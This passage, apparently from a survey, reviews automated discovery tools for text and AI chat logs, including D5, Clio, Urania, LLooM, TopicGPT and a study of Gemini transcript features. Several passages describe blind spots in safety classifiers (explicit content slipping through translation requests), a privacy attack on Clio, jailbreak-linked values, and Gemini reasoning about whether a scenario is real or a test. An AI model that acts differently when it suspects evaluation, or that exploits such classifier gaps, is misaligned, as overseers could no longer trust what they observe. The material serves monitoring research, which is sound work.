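OPEND5 contains 675 real problems, most without a known answer. The researchers collected them over nine months, mainly from the social sciences, the humanities, machine learning and business. Typical problems compare reviews by first-class and economy passengers, or lies and honest statements from the board game Diplomacy. Each pair of collections contains about 17,000 texts on average. D5 returned 3,296 discoveries on 402 of the problems.

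People checked only 21 of these. The researchers picked ones that seemed meaningful, needed no expert knowledge and were likely to pass, and paid about $1,500 for the ratings. They then corrected for testing several hypotheses at once. The paper gives the number that passed as 15 in one place and 13 in another, and its table lists 13.

### Proposing and filtering on the same data

The researchers split every collection in half. D5 proposed and filtered its hypotheses using the same first half. Only the human raters used the second half, and only for the 21 selected discoveries, so the other 3,275 were never tested on held-out data.

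The filter can therefore confirm a difference that is due to chance. Suppose that two hotels each have the weather mentioned in 20% of their reviews, and that the first half of the data has 50 reviews of each. By chance, 17 of the first hotel's reviews mention it and 7 of the second's. The describer proposes this difference as a hypothesis, and the filter, which uses the same 100 reviews, computes a V′ of 0.34 − 0.14 = 0.20. In the second half, the difference would probably be close to zero. The hypothesis has a p-value of about 0.01, so the threshold of 0.001 would still reject it, but a larger chance difference could pass.

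In D5's results, however, the reused data may not be the main problem. All 13 discoveries in the table have a higher V′ than V, with averages of 0.29 and 0.12. The two figures come from different halves of the data and from different judges. With thousands of texts in a typical half, chance should rarely produce a gap that large. Even if none of the roughly 81,000 hypotheses D5 tested had been true, a threshold of 0.001 on fresh data would have let through only about 80.

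Disagreement between the model and the raters probably explains more of the gap. For the claim that poems in one cluster use "vivid imagery and metaphors to convey a feeling", V′ was 0.45 but V was 0.09. The model may have judged by loose association, or the raters may have been inconsistent, which would pull V toward zero. The researchers also chose discoveries that looked likely to pass, which favors those with an inflated V′.

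A separate experiment gives another reason to distrust a model's scores. The researchers trained FLAN-T5 to propose hypotheses that it scored highly itself, using groups of four texts. The average score from FLAN-T5 (V′) rose from 0.22 to 0.37, but the average score from humans (V) rose only from 0.07 to 0.10. Testing on held-out texts would not have revealed this gap, because the same model would have judged those texts too.

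### What D5 found about language models

OPEND5 includes problems that compare texts generated by two language models, but none of the 13 listed discoveries comes from such a problem. Two of the 13 concern models' errors.

In one case, the researchers compared two language models, Curie (a version of GPT-3) and Tk-Instruct, on classifying whether a statement supports or undermines a claim. Among the undermining statements, the ones that only Tk-Instruct classified correctly were more likely to contain "language that is positive or uplifting" (V = 0.12). Curie may have treated "undermining" as "negative in tone". For example, "Zoos give children a lifelong love of animals" is cheerful but undermines the claim that zoos should close. This finding is useful because a developer can test the suggested cause by rewriting the same arguments in a gloomier tone. The researchers did not report such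 a test.

The other case involved two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. One was trained on SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, and the other on MNLI, which covers more kinds of writing. Among MNLI test items, an informal tone was more common in those that only the MNLI-trained model got right (V = 0.08). The researchers suggest that this model had seen more informal language. The difference is small, and the explanation is plausible but untested.

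D5 can also label clusters by treating one cluster as A and all other texts as B. It described a cluster of Wikipedia sentences as referring to popular culture, with a V of 0.21, tied for the highest in the table. The other discovery with a V of 0.21 was that headlines from 2020 mention the coronavirus more often than those from 2019, which is valid but unsurprising.

### Limits

A high V shows a correlation but does not establish its cause. D5 found that women mentioned children or family more often than men when describing happy moments (V = 0.08). As Zhong, Zhang and colleagues point out, women might mention people in general more often. Raters who associate women with family could also see the theme in women's descriptions where it is absent, and a model trained on their ratings could learn to make the same mistake.

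The wording of a hypothesis can also produce a false difference. When D5 compared reviews of American Airlines and Delta, the describer proposed "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Taken literally, this can be true only of American Airlines reviews, so its V would be positive even if Delta's staff were just as rude. Removing the airline's name solves the problem, but D5 did not do this reliably.

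D5 also lists near-duplicates as separate discoveries, such as that reviews complain of rude, unprofessional staff and that they complain of rude, unhelpful staff. Its scores do not penalize this repetition, so a long list of discoveries may contain far fewer distinct findings. Ordinary raters also cannot judge some hypotheses, such as whether a contract contains an irrevocable license.

### What later systems kept

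The describers and judges used in D3 and D5 are now obsolete, but researchers still split the work between a describer and a judge. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023), which introduces VisDiff, applies this method to photographs. VisDiff proposes differences from captions of the images. The researchers also tried using the images themselves and their embeddings, but captions worked best on the hardest test when CLIP was the judge. *RadDiff* (2026) adapts VisDiff to medical scans. Its describer sees only 20 images from each set, because no existing model can reliably reason over thousands. D3 needed a separate judge for much the same reason.

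D5's measure of validity has also lasted, since Jiang and colleagues subtract frequencies in much the same way. They found that Grok-4 asked users for more details 45.6 percentage points more often than GPT-5 did. GPT-OSS-120B produced garbled special characters 35.4 percentage points more often than a Qwen3 model, a difference few people would think to test for.

Two later papers address these limits. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps D5's yes-or-no descriptions but chooses several together. Its method repeatedly finds the description that contributes least to the overall fit and tries to replace it, so a description that only paraphrases another should soon be replaced. The method can still merge categories. On one encyclopedia dataset, its best match for both "animal" and "plant" was "a specific species of plant or animal". *Conditional Hypothesis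 Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses correlation by letting researchers name other factors for a statistical model to account for when it selects features. In the example of happy moments, a researcher could include how often each person mentions people in general. This helps only with factors that researchers have thought of.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares a model before and after a change, and corrects D5's reuse of data. Both versions answer the same prompts, which rules out differences that come from the prompts. A describer reads about 20 pairs of replies on related prompts and proposes one hypothesis. A judge then scores replies to other prompts without knowing which version wrote them. The researchers tested this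 method by giving one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personas. In all four runs for each persona, at least one confirmed hypothesis identified it, but this standard is lenient because each run produced up to 35 hypotheses. On average, the method identified the persona from 65% of the groups of prompts, and the remaining confirmed hypotheses typically described related but vaguer traits.

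## Clio: grouping a million conversations with an AI assistant

Unlike D5, which needs two collections of text and a goal, Clio is for an analyst who has one enormous collection and no particular question. Anthropic built it to study the conversations people have with Claude. Tamkin and colleagues presented the system in December 2024, along with an analysis of one million conversations from a week in October. Most of Anthropic's staff are not allowed to read such conversations, so Claude reads them, and analysts see only the clusters and some statistics about them.

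### From conversations to a map

Clio first extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation. A program computes the simple ones, such as the number of turns. For the others, a small and cheap model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers a question about each conversation. The answer can be a category, such as the language, or a number, such as a rating from 1 to 5 of how concerning the conversation is. It can also be a sentence or two, as with the question "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?"

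The analyst picks one of the written facets to cluster. An embedding model turns each answer into 768 numbers, and k-means groups them, often into thousands of clusters. Tamkin and colleagues adjust the number of clusters to the size of the dataset but keep the exact values secret, because someone running many fake accounts could use them to work out how much activity would go unnoticed.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then names each cluster after reading 50 random summaries from it and the 50 summaries outside it that are closest to its center. The outside summaries encourage specific names. For example, a model that saw only math problems might write "Help with homework". Seeing history essays from the next cluster gives it a reason to write "Assist with high school math homework" instead. D3 similarly contrasts two collections.

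Nobody can browse thousands of clusters, so Claude also arranges them in a hierarchy. K-means sorts the clusters into neighborhoods of about 40, because all the names together might not fit into one prompt. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighborhood, merges duplicates across neighborhoods, assigns every cluster to the category that fits best, and renames each category to match what ended up in it. It repeats this until only a few categories are left. At each level, the number of categories is roughly the number at the level below times a fixed ratio:

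ratio = (number of top categories / number of base clusters)^(1 / (levels − 1))

With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, the ratio is (10/1,000)^(1/2) = 0.1, so the levels have 1,000, 100 and 10 categories.

The instructions for this step tell Claude that names that clearly describe harmful behavior are "slightly preferred", because vague names would be useless to a safety team. The number of alarming names in a hierarchy is therefore a poor guide to how much harmful activity there was.

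The last stage produces a two-dimensional map of the clusters. An analyst can zoom in on it and color the clusters by any other facet, such as the share of conversations in Spanish. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, of which $45 pays for extracting the facets.

### How the facet limits the categories

The question behind a facet limits the categories, just as the summarizing instruction did for the eight invented replies. For the request facet, Clio starts the answer with "The user's overall request for the assistant is to". The cluster names must also be commands, such as "Brainstorm ideas for a birthday party", so every category will be something that users ask for.

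In an invented conversation, a user asks Claude in Spanish for help with a crossword clue. Claude gives a wrong answer, the user corrects it, and Claude apologizes and repeats the mistake.

| Facet | Answer for this conversation | What the analyst gets |
|---|---|---|
| What is the user's request? | Get help with a crossword clue | A cluster such as "Solve word puzzles" |
| What is the main language? | Spanish | A count for each language |
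| How does the assistant respond to correction? | Apologizes and repeats the error | A cluster such as "Apologize without fixing the mistake" |

A run on the first facet will never produce the last cluster, no matter how many conversations show the behavior. The map offers a partial way around this. An analyst can color a map of requests by the share that Claude refused and may notice refusals concentrated in an unexpected place, but only if someone has thought to measure refusals.

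### The test with known answers

Nobody knows the true distribution of topics in real traffic, so Tamkin and colleagues made a dataset with known topics. They wrote 20 broad topics, such as "financial planning and investment", and had Claude divide each into narrower topics, write user messages about them, and reply. This produced 19,476 conversations, spread evenly across 15 languages.

Clio summarized and clustered the conversations without access to the topics. The researchers then used the 20 true topics as the next level of the hierarchy, and Claude assigned each cluster to one of them. A conversation counted as correct if its cluster was assigned to its true topic. Clio got 94% right, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. On a second set of conversations, about 18 harmful topics, accuracy was 84%. Some of those topics overlapped,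 and Claude was sometimes evasive, which probably also made the conversations worse.

The 94% result shows that summarizing and clustering keep broad topics apart, but because the researchers supplied those topics, it does not show that Clio would have generated them. When Clio built its own hierarchy from the same data, most of the categories were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

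Real traffic is also harder. Each artificial conversation had one intended topic, and each topic had nearly a thousand conversations, whereas real users change the subject and some of what they do is rare. Claude also wrote both sides of the artificial conversations, and its own prose may be easier for it to summarize than a hurried user's. A manual check of 200 real conversations partly addresses these problems. Reviewers judged the summary accurate for 93% of a random half and 98% of a half that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. The usual error was to omit some requests from a long conversation and keep the more harmful ones. None of these tests involved the assistant's behavior, so the 94% is weak evidence of how well Clio would group, for example, ways of flattering a user.

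### Four layers of privacy

Clio has four safeguards against revealing private information. The model that summarizes each conversation has instructions to omit names and other identifying details. Clio then drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. The model that names the clusters also has instructions to omit private details. Finally, Claude rates each cluster's description from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (contains nothing identifying), and Clio removes clusters rated below 3. A description rated 3 might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

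Tamkin and colleagues used the same scale to measure leaks at each stage for 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4, and none scored lower. The rater was a language model, but it was correct on about 98% of 1,237 test descriptions, roughly half of which contained invented private details.

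Those figures measure accidental leaks. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a deliberate attack on a local copy of Clio, not the live system. They recovered medical details from up to 65% of synthetic target chats. Anthropic commissioned an audit from Imperial College London for its 2026 pilot program, and the auditors could not reidentify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider an attacker like theirs.

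The disagreement is hard to settle because Clio's protection depends on how well language models follow instructions. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, present a similar system from Google with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Let M be the procedure that turns conversations into a report, let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one conversation, and let E be any set of possible reports. The guarantee is

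P(M(x) is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) is in E) + δ

If ε is 1 and δ is 0, including a person's conversation can make any given report at most 2.7 times as likely, so nobody can learn much about that conversation from the report, whatever else they know.

Urania uses a private form of k-means and adds random noise to the cluster sizes. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a prepared list, typically of about 200. Urania also adds noise to the keyword counts, and the describer receives only the most common keywords, not the conversations or their summaries. This limits discovery, because a behavior with no keyword on the list cannot appear in any description.

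### Privacy against discovery

The minimum cluster size causes a similar problem in Clio. Suppose the minimum is 50 accounts, and 30 people in a million conversations ask for help with a new kind of fraud. If k-means puts those 30 conversations in their own cluster, Clio will delete the cluster. If k-means puts them in a cluster of 1,000 conversations about banking, only one or two will be among the 50 samples given to the describer, and the description will probably not mention fraud. Hiding small groups protects users' privacy, but it also hides groups that safety teams are often looking for.

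Anthropic runs a separate version of Clio for safety work. It omits the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and its results "can be linked back to individual accounts", according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* Only a few authorized staff may see them. This seems a reasonable compromise, but it prevents outsiders from checking the most sensitive findings. It also doesn't help Clio find an isolated dangerous conversation.

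### What Clio found

The ordinary version found that coding was the most common use of Claude. The thousands of smaller clusters included dream interpretation, disaster preparedness and counting the r's in "strawberry". Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about caring for the elderly.

The safety version found misuse that was invisible in any single conversation. In one large cluster, many accounts asked Claude for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation and removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. A third investigation found accounts reselling access to Claude. Some of these operations used formats that a search for matching text would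 have missed, but Clio grouped their conversations because the summaries had similar meanings.

Clustering is well suited to detecting this kind of abuse because a coordinated operation produces many similar conversations. Authorized staff read the flagged conversations before acting, and Anthropic did not ban accounts automatically based on clusters.

Anthropic also used Clio when it expected surprises but did not know what they would be. In October 2024 it launched Claude's ability to operate a computer, and soon afterward it ran Clio on conversations that used this ability. It also ran Clio on conversations about politics before the US election that year. For the election, Claude first selected every conversation even loosely related to American politics. Most of the election activity that Anthropic then removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which its rules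 prohibit.

Another study looked for errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers, the models that flag harmful conversations. Claude rated how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, and the study compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the clusters where they disagreed were of interest because they could reveal classifier errors.

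The classifiers flagged too many requests for help with résumés, perhaps because a résumé full of personal details looks like an attempt to track someone. They also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and harmless programming questions about security. But they often missed sexually explicit material when users asked to have it translated. They flagged 60% of a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% of a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes.

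These clusters resemble the slices in image classification, with Claude's rating in place of the correct answer. Claude's ratings of 200 conversations correlated well with people's (0.84), but they can be wrong. It is obvious which system was wrong about the résumés, but less obvious for the role-play cluster, since some of the unflagged 69% may have been mild. A missed flag also does not mean that Claude complied, because it may have refused.

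### From users' requests to Claude's values

These findings all concern what people do with Claude. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) changed the facet to study what Claude does. The study started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgment, such as requests for career advice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values the assistant expressed in each one, using labels of one to four words. A value was any consideration of what is good or important that seemed to guide a reply, whether or not the assistant stated it.

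This produced 3,307 different values, with an average of four per conversation. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%. Clio's method for building hierarchies reduced the list to 266 groups, then 26, then 5, and the researchers edited the names by hand. Practical values made up 31.4% of all mentions, epistemic values (those about knowledge) 22.2%, social values 21.4%, protective values 13.9% and personal values 11.1%.

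It is hardly news that an assistant is helpful, so the researchers also asked which values were unusually common in which tasks. For each pair of a task and a value they calculated

r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − p) × (1 − q))

O is the number of conversations with both the task and the value, E is the number expected if the two were unrelated, and p and q are the shares of all conversations with the task and with the value. Suppose 500 of 10,000 conversations are about relationships and 200 express "healthy boundaries". If the two were unrelated, about 10 conversations would have both. If 60 do, r is 50 / √(10 × 0.95 × 0.98), or about 16. Huang and colleagues required r to exceed 4.33, a high threshold because they were testing 3,307 values at once. They found that "healthy boundaries" was strongly associated with relationship advice, and that "historical accuracy" had an r of 24.55 with controversial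 historical events.

The most useful discovery was among the rarest values, a few of which nobody wanted Claude to have, such as "dominance" and "amorality". Most of these occurred about 0.01% of the time, which would be about 30 of the 308,210 conversations. They were signs of possible jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, and the researchers passed them on to the safety teams. K-means might have hidden so few conversations in a larger cluster, but a short label with its own count could still be noticed.

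### How far to trust the values

Human reviewers agreed with Claude's list of values in 79 of 80 conversations (98.8%), all of which users had submitted as feedback. The reviewers judged whether Claude's list was good, which is an easier test to pass than matching lists they had written independently. The researchers did not measure how often reviewers agreed with each other.

The wording of the question matters more. Huang and colleagues also tried a version that asked only for values the assistant had explicitly stated, and they compare the two on a WildChat conversation in which someone asked for shorter product titles. The original question produced "helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence", while the stricter one produced "none". Both answers are defensible, but only the first counts competent editing as expressing values. The finding that Claude expressed a value in 98.6%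 of the subjective conversations therefore depends heavily on what counts as expressing one. So does the contrast with users, who expressed none in 54.9% of them, because the researchers counted only explicit statements for users.

Claude's values are also hard to separate from the content it writes on request. If a user asks for a prayer, for example, it is unclear whether "religious devotion" should count as one of Claude's values. The researchers also acknowledge that Claude, as the judge of Claude's responses, may have been predisposed to see helpfulness in them.

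The study also found that Claude 3 Opus both strongly supported and strongly resisted users' values more often than the two Sonnet models did. But people used Opus for different things, especially academic papers and fiction, so the researchers also compared the models on similar tasks.

| Conversations | Response to the user's values | 3.5 Sonnet | 3.7 Sonnet | 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjective | Strong support | 27.8% | 28.4% | 43.8% |
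| All subjective | Strong resistance | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Creative writing | Strong support | 40.2% | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| Creative writing | Strong resistance | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Software development | Strong support | 12.5% | 15.6% | 10.2% |
| Software development | Strong resistance | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

(For the two specific tasks, 9% of the conversations in the 3.5 Sonnet column came from other models.)

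Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus remains more "values-laden" when the task is similar, but their numbers only partly support this. Strong support was more common from Opus than from the Sonnet models in creative writing but less common in software development, and strong resistance was less common in both. Opus's higher overall resistance must therefore come from other kinds of conversation, so the difference may partly reflect what people asked of it. The Opus sample was also small, with 9,218 subjective conversations compared with about 300,000 for each Sonnet model.

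### Clio in 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights". The three outside groups in its pilot program each wrote their own facets for about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic still dropped clusters with too few conversations or accounts.

A group at Stanford found that over half of the conversations involved consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used Claude's estimates of how long coding tasks would have taken without AI, and its early results suggest that newer models save more time. Claude's estimates correlated with real completion times from an earlier study, which is a better check than most facets get.

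A group at Oxford studied both sides of the conversation. When Claude was warm, users tended to be more positive, and when it refused or disagreed, they tended to push back. These early results are correlations, and the influence may also run the other way, with cheerful users making Claude warmer. Claude also judged both sides from the same text, so its impression of one could have affected its judgment of the other.

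In what it shared with the outside groups, Anthropic altered or removed categories that described how users had got around its safeguards, but it kept most other evidence of misuse. This affected less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why. The precaution is sensible, but methods for getting around safeguards are among the unexpected things that outside safety researchers would most want to know about.

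Google has since used Urania to study how people generate and edit images with AI. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports that evaluators had preferred Urania's summaries to those of a system without a formal privacy guarantee. This suggests that such a guarantee need not make descriptions of common uses worse, but it is not evidence about rare uses.

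Anthropic has also used Clio to design tests. According to an online index to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic clustered real conversations by whether they drew negative, neutral or positive emotional expression from existing models, then used the clusters as starting points for simulated conversations. In a separate test of which tasks the model prefers, clusters of real use informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks.

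## LLooM, TopicGPT and the labeling of Gemini transcripts

Clio groups short answers to a question an analyst has chosen. Topic models, an older family of tools, need no question. They sort documents by subject and list the subjects. TopicGPT (2023) and LLooM (2024) use language models for much of this work, and a later project used a similar method to list the behaviors of Google's Gemini models.

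### What older topic models return

The classic topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), from 2003. It treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities over words. It infers the topics from which words tend to occur together. An article about a hospital's budget might be 60% a topic in which "patient" and "doctor" are likely and 40% a topic in which "tax" and "spending" are. The analyst sees the most likely words in each topic and has to guess what they have in common. In an example from *TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023), LDA assigned an article about a classical music festival in Chicago's Grant Park to the topic "city, building, area, new, park".

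BERTopic, a popular newer tool, embeds the documents, clusters the embeddings (often with HDBSCAN) and lists the words that set each cluster apart. The clusters still group documents by subject. In *Concept Induction*, Lam, Teoh and colleagues (2024) got topics such as "women, power, female" from social media posts about feminism, which would not tell an analyst how the posts describe women in power.

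Word lists are even worse at describing behavior, because people and models can do the same thing in very different words. Of the eight invented chatbot replies, all four medical ones contain "ibuprofen", but the three refusals have no word in common. Researchers still use BERTopic on chat logs, mainly to study the users. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) leaves out the AI's messages because they are longer than the users' and could dominate the topics. That makes sense for studying what users want, but it removes the model's behavior from the data.

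### How LLooM works

Lam and colleagues call their alternative "concept induction." A concept has a name and an inclusion criterion, a question that a language model can answer about any text, such as "Does the text example criticize feminism?" LLooM produces concepts in five steps.

In the **Distill** step, a language model copies the relevant quotations from each text, then condenses them into a few bullet points of five to eight words each. For example, the invented reply "Great question! I can't recommend a dose, but your pharmacist can" might become "praises the user for asking", "declines to recommend a dose" and "refers the user to a pharmacist".

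**Cluster.** LLooM pools the bullet points from all the texts and groups their embeddings with HDBSCAN. The three points above can end up in three different groups, so one reply can contribute to three concepts.

In the Synthesize step, GPT-4 reads a group of bullet points and looks for patterns among them. For each pattern, it writes a short name and an inclusion criterion, and picks one or two points as the best examples. It does not have to describe the whole group, because clusters are often noisy and a name that fits every item in a noisy cluster is usually vague.

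**Score.** A language model applies each criterion to every text and answers on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". LLooM converts each answer to a number from 1 to 0.

LLooM can then loop, running again on the texts that fit no concept or only a generic one, which is a concept that matches at least half of the collection. Suppose "Gives information" matches 120 of 200 replies, 70 of which match no other concept, and another 20 replies match nothing. The second round would look for new concepts in those 90 replies.

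An analyst can also supply a "seed", such as "displays of emotion", to steer the summaries and concepts. In the researchers' examples, a run on a sample of about 200 texts took 14 minutes and cost $1.44 on average, with scoring accounting for 80% of the cost. No step checks that the quotations are exact or the bullet points accurate, and the concepts vary from one run to the next.

### How LLooM compared with BERTopic and GPT-4

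On four collections, LLooM found twice as many good topics as BERTopic on average, and it left fewer texts without a category. Of 496 posts about feminism, LLooM left 9.5% uncategorized and BERTopic left 44.4%. Some of LLooM's concepts, such as "Devaluation of men" and "Expressing frustration", described attitude or manner. But LLooM missed half of BERTopic's eight topics, including patriarchy and unequal pay.

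Lam and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of known topics that matched at least one generated concept. They compared LLooM with GPT-4 Turbo, which read all the documents at once and received the same instructions LLooM uses to synthesize concepts.

| Documents | LLooM | GPT-4 Turbo alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 81% | 82% |
| Summaries of bills in the US Congress | 74% | 56% |
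| Artificial texts on politics, broad topics | 98% | 98% |
| Artificial texts on politics, narrow topics | 71% | 55% |

BERTopic did much worse, with 29% on the bills. LLooM's extra steps made no difference on Wikipedia or on broad topics, but they helped with narrow ones, which are closer to what someone looking for unexpected behavior wants. Coverage does not penalize concepts that match no known topic, so adding concepts can never lower the score. The known topics were subjects, like health or education, so the test could not show whether LLooM is good at finding attitudes or behaviors.

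The scoring step agreed with human labels 91% of the time, but only 70% of the texts it marked as matching a concept really did. Counts based on these scores may therefore be too high, especially for rare concepts.

Two researchers also used LLooM on data they had already published about. One of them, who studied hostility between political parties on Facebook, rated 18 of LLooM's 20 concepts as helpful, compared with 5 of BERTopic's 8 topics. One concept led the researcher to a pattern they had not noticed, in which hostile posts attacked the other party's positions. The researcher also worried that starting from ready-made categories might affect their judgment.

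### How TopicGPT works

TopicGPT uses GPT-4 to build a list of topics instead of clustering the documents' embeddings. Each topic has a label and a one-sentence description, and the list starts with two examples written by a person. GPT-4 reads a sample of about 1,000 documents one at a time, together with the list, and for each document either chooses a listed topic or adds a new one.

The list soon contains repetitions, so TopicGPT finds pairs of topics with similar embeddings and has GPT-4 merge the near-duplicates. It also drops topics that came up only a few times. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, then assigns the rest of the documents to the remaining topics and quotes a passage from each document in support. The quotation lets a person quickly check that the topic is present, but not whether it is the main one.

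Pham and colleagues scored the result by matching each human category to the group of documents that fits it best. Suppose people filed 100 articles under music, and TopicGPT put 60 of them in a group of 80. The group's precision is 60/80 = 0.75 and its recall is 60/100 = 0.6. The harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low, is 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6) = 0.67. TopicGPT's average score over all categories was 0.74 on Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.64 for LDA and 0.58 for BERTopic. On the bills, the three methods scored 0.57, 0.52 and 0.39.

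Three people also compared the lists of topics with the human categories. They judged 32% of TopicGPT's topics for the bills to be misaligned (mostly too broad or too narrow), compared with 80% of LDA's. But TopicGPT had merged its topics into 24, close to the 21 human categories, while LDA's list had 79. Before merging, TopicGPT also had 79 topics, and 70% of those were misaligned. Most of TopicGPT's advantage therefore came from having a shorter list, and the annotators never saw an LDA list with 24 topics.

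The number of topics also changed, from 79 to 118, when GPT-4 received the same bills in a different order, though the documents' topics matched the human categories almost as well as before. Dropping infrequent topics removed "Culture", which applied to only 23 of the 32,661 bills, and could remove a model's rare behaviors in the same way.

In 2023, GPT-4 was the only model TopicGPT tested that could write a usable list of topics. GPT-3.5 produced 151 topics and the small open model Mistral-7B produced 1,418, most of them too specific. Cheap models can now do this step. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a study of online advice, used TopicGPT's approach with six inexpensive models, which proposed 930 labels. Claude Sonnet 4 then merged these into 70 categories, so the final list still depended heavily on one model.

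### Later tests and successors

*Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) tested whether any of these topics help people understand a collection. In the study, 120 participants answered questions, such as what policies on land use and wildlife have in common, before and after using one of four tools: LDA, TopicGPT, LLooM, or the researchers' own BASS, in which the user writes the topics with suggestions from a language model. Answers improved with every tool, and automatic scores showed few significant differences between the tools. Human raters preferred the answers of people who had used BASS. On questions about the bills, they also preferred answers written with TopicGPT or LLooM to those written with LDA.

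TopicGPT did poorly on a second collection, 2,000 invented summaries of science fiction stories about contact with non-human intelligence. It produced a single topic, "Science and Technology", with three subtopics. The bills may be an easy test. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to guess the topics without showing it any of the texts, over 95% of its guesses for the bills were on the human list, compared with none for the science fiction. Both LLooM and TopicGPT had used the bills as a benchmark, so part of their success may reflect what the model had learned in training.

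Newer comparisons don't show a clear winner either. In *Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling* (2025), TopicGPT's topics for scientific abstracts were slightly less coherent and less varied than those from the study's own method, and a clustering method produced the most coherent topics. *LLM as Attention-Informed NTM and Topic Modeling as long-input Generation* (2025) reports that models that can read more text at once did not reliably produce better topics, which suggests that long inputs alone will not replace sampling and merging.

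All these scores depend on a reference list or on a formula for coherence. *A Computational Method for Measuring Open Codes in Qualitative Analysis* avoids both by merging the category lists of several people and models, then measuring how much of the merged list each contributor covers and how much no other contributor found. This is better suited to discovery, since a category missing from everyone else's list counts as new instead of wrong. A person would still have to check such a category, because it could be a hallucination.

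Researchers have also begun to use LLooM on AI systems. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) pooled the answers of four AI search engines and an ordinary one to the same query, used LLooM to propose concepts, and measured what share of the concepts each engine's answer contained. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) used an adapted version to extract 240 concepts from texts about system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a chatbot. It used as seeds the three broad questions from an earlier manual analysis of some of the material.

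*Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2024) adapted LLooM's method to suggest concepts from pairs of inputs and outputs, so that developers could write rules for a model's behavior. Twelve safety experts at Apple tried the tool on a model that summarizes messages. They wrote rules against summaries that guessed people's genders wrongly or repeated hurtful names, and noticed that blocking violent content could hide a threat the reader needed to know about. The tool matched examples to concepts with 85.8% accuracy.

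### Features of 100,000 Gemini transcripts

*LLM-Driven Feature Discovery*, a report on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, applies a similar idea to far more data. The researchers took 100,000 chat transcripts and split each one into the user's messages, Gemini's thoughts (the reasoning it writes before answering) and Gemini's responses. A language model read each piece separately and listed 10 to 20 notable features. The researchers embedded these features and clustered those from messages, thoughts and responses separately. A language model then read 100 random features from each cluster and gave the cluster a name of about five words.

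The report's total of 20,000 features is probably the number of clusters, because 300,000 pieces with at least 10 features each would yield at least 3 million features.

The prompt asked for features that were surprising, distinct from one another, and neither too narrow nor too broad. It gave examples, including "The model is depressed", "Talks about apples" and "Sycophantic response", with a warning not to rely on them too much. To sort the resulting clusters, another language model rated how interesting each would be to a safety researcher.

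The researchers found the most interesting behaviors in Gemini's thoughts. The model considered how many tokens it could generate, weighed whether a scenario was real or a role-play, and got stuck in infinite loops. A safety team would want to know about all three. The second was not entirely unprompted, because it is close to one of the prompt's examples, "Displays evaluations awareness". The published examples leave out clusters about idiosyncratic parts of Gemini's thoughts, and those clusters may have been some of the strangest.

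The researchers then tried to predict when a behavior would occur. For each of the 1,000 most common clusters of thoughts and responses, they trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up positive or negative weights for the features present in the user's messages. They scored the predictions by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which Pham and colleagues also used.

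This mostly failed, and most of the exceptions were obvious. The best-predicted feature of a response was HTTP status codes, the error numbers that web servers return, which tended to appear when the user mentioned a programming interface (F1 of 0.89). Responses in Portuguese (0.85) followed messages in Portuguese, and answers in a box (0.80) followed math problems. For thoughts, the best score was 0.78, for estimating someone's age, and the fifth best was 0.53.

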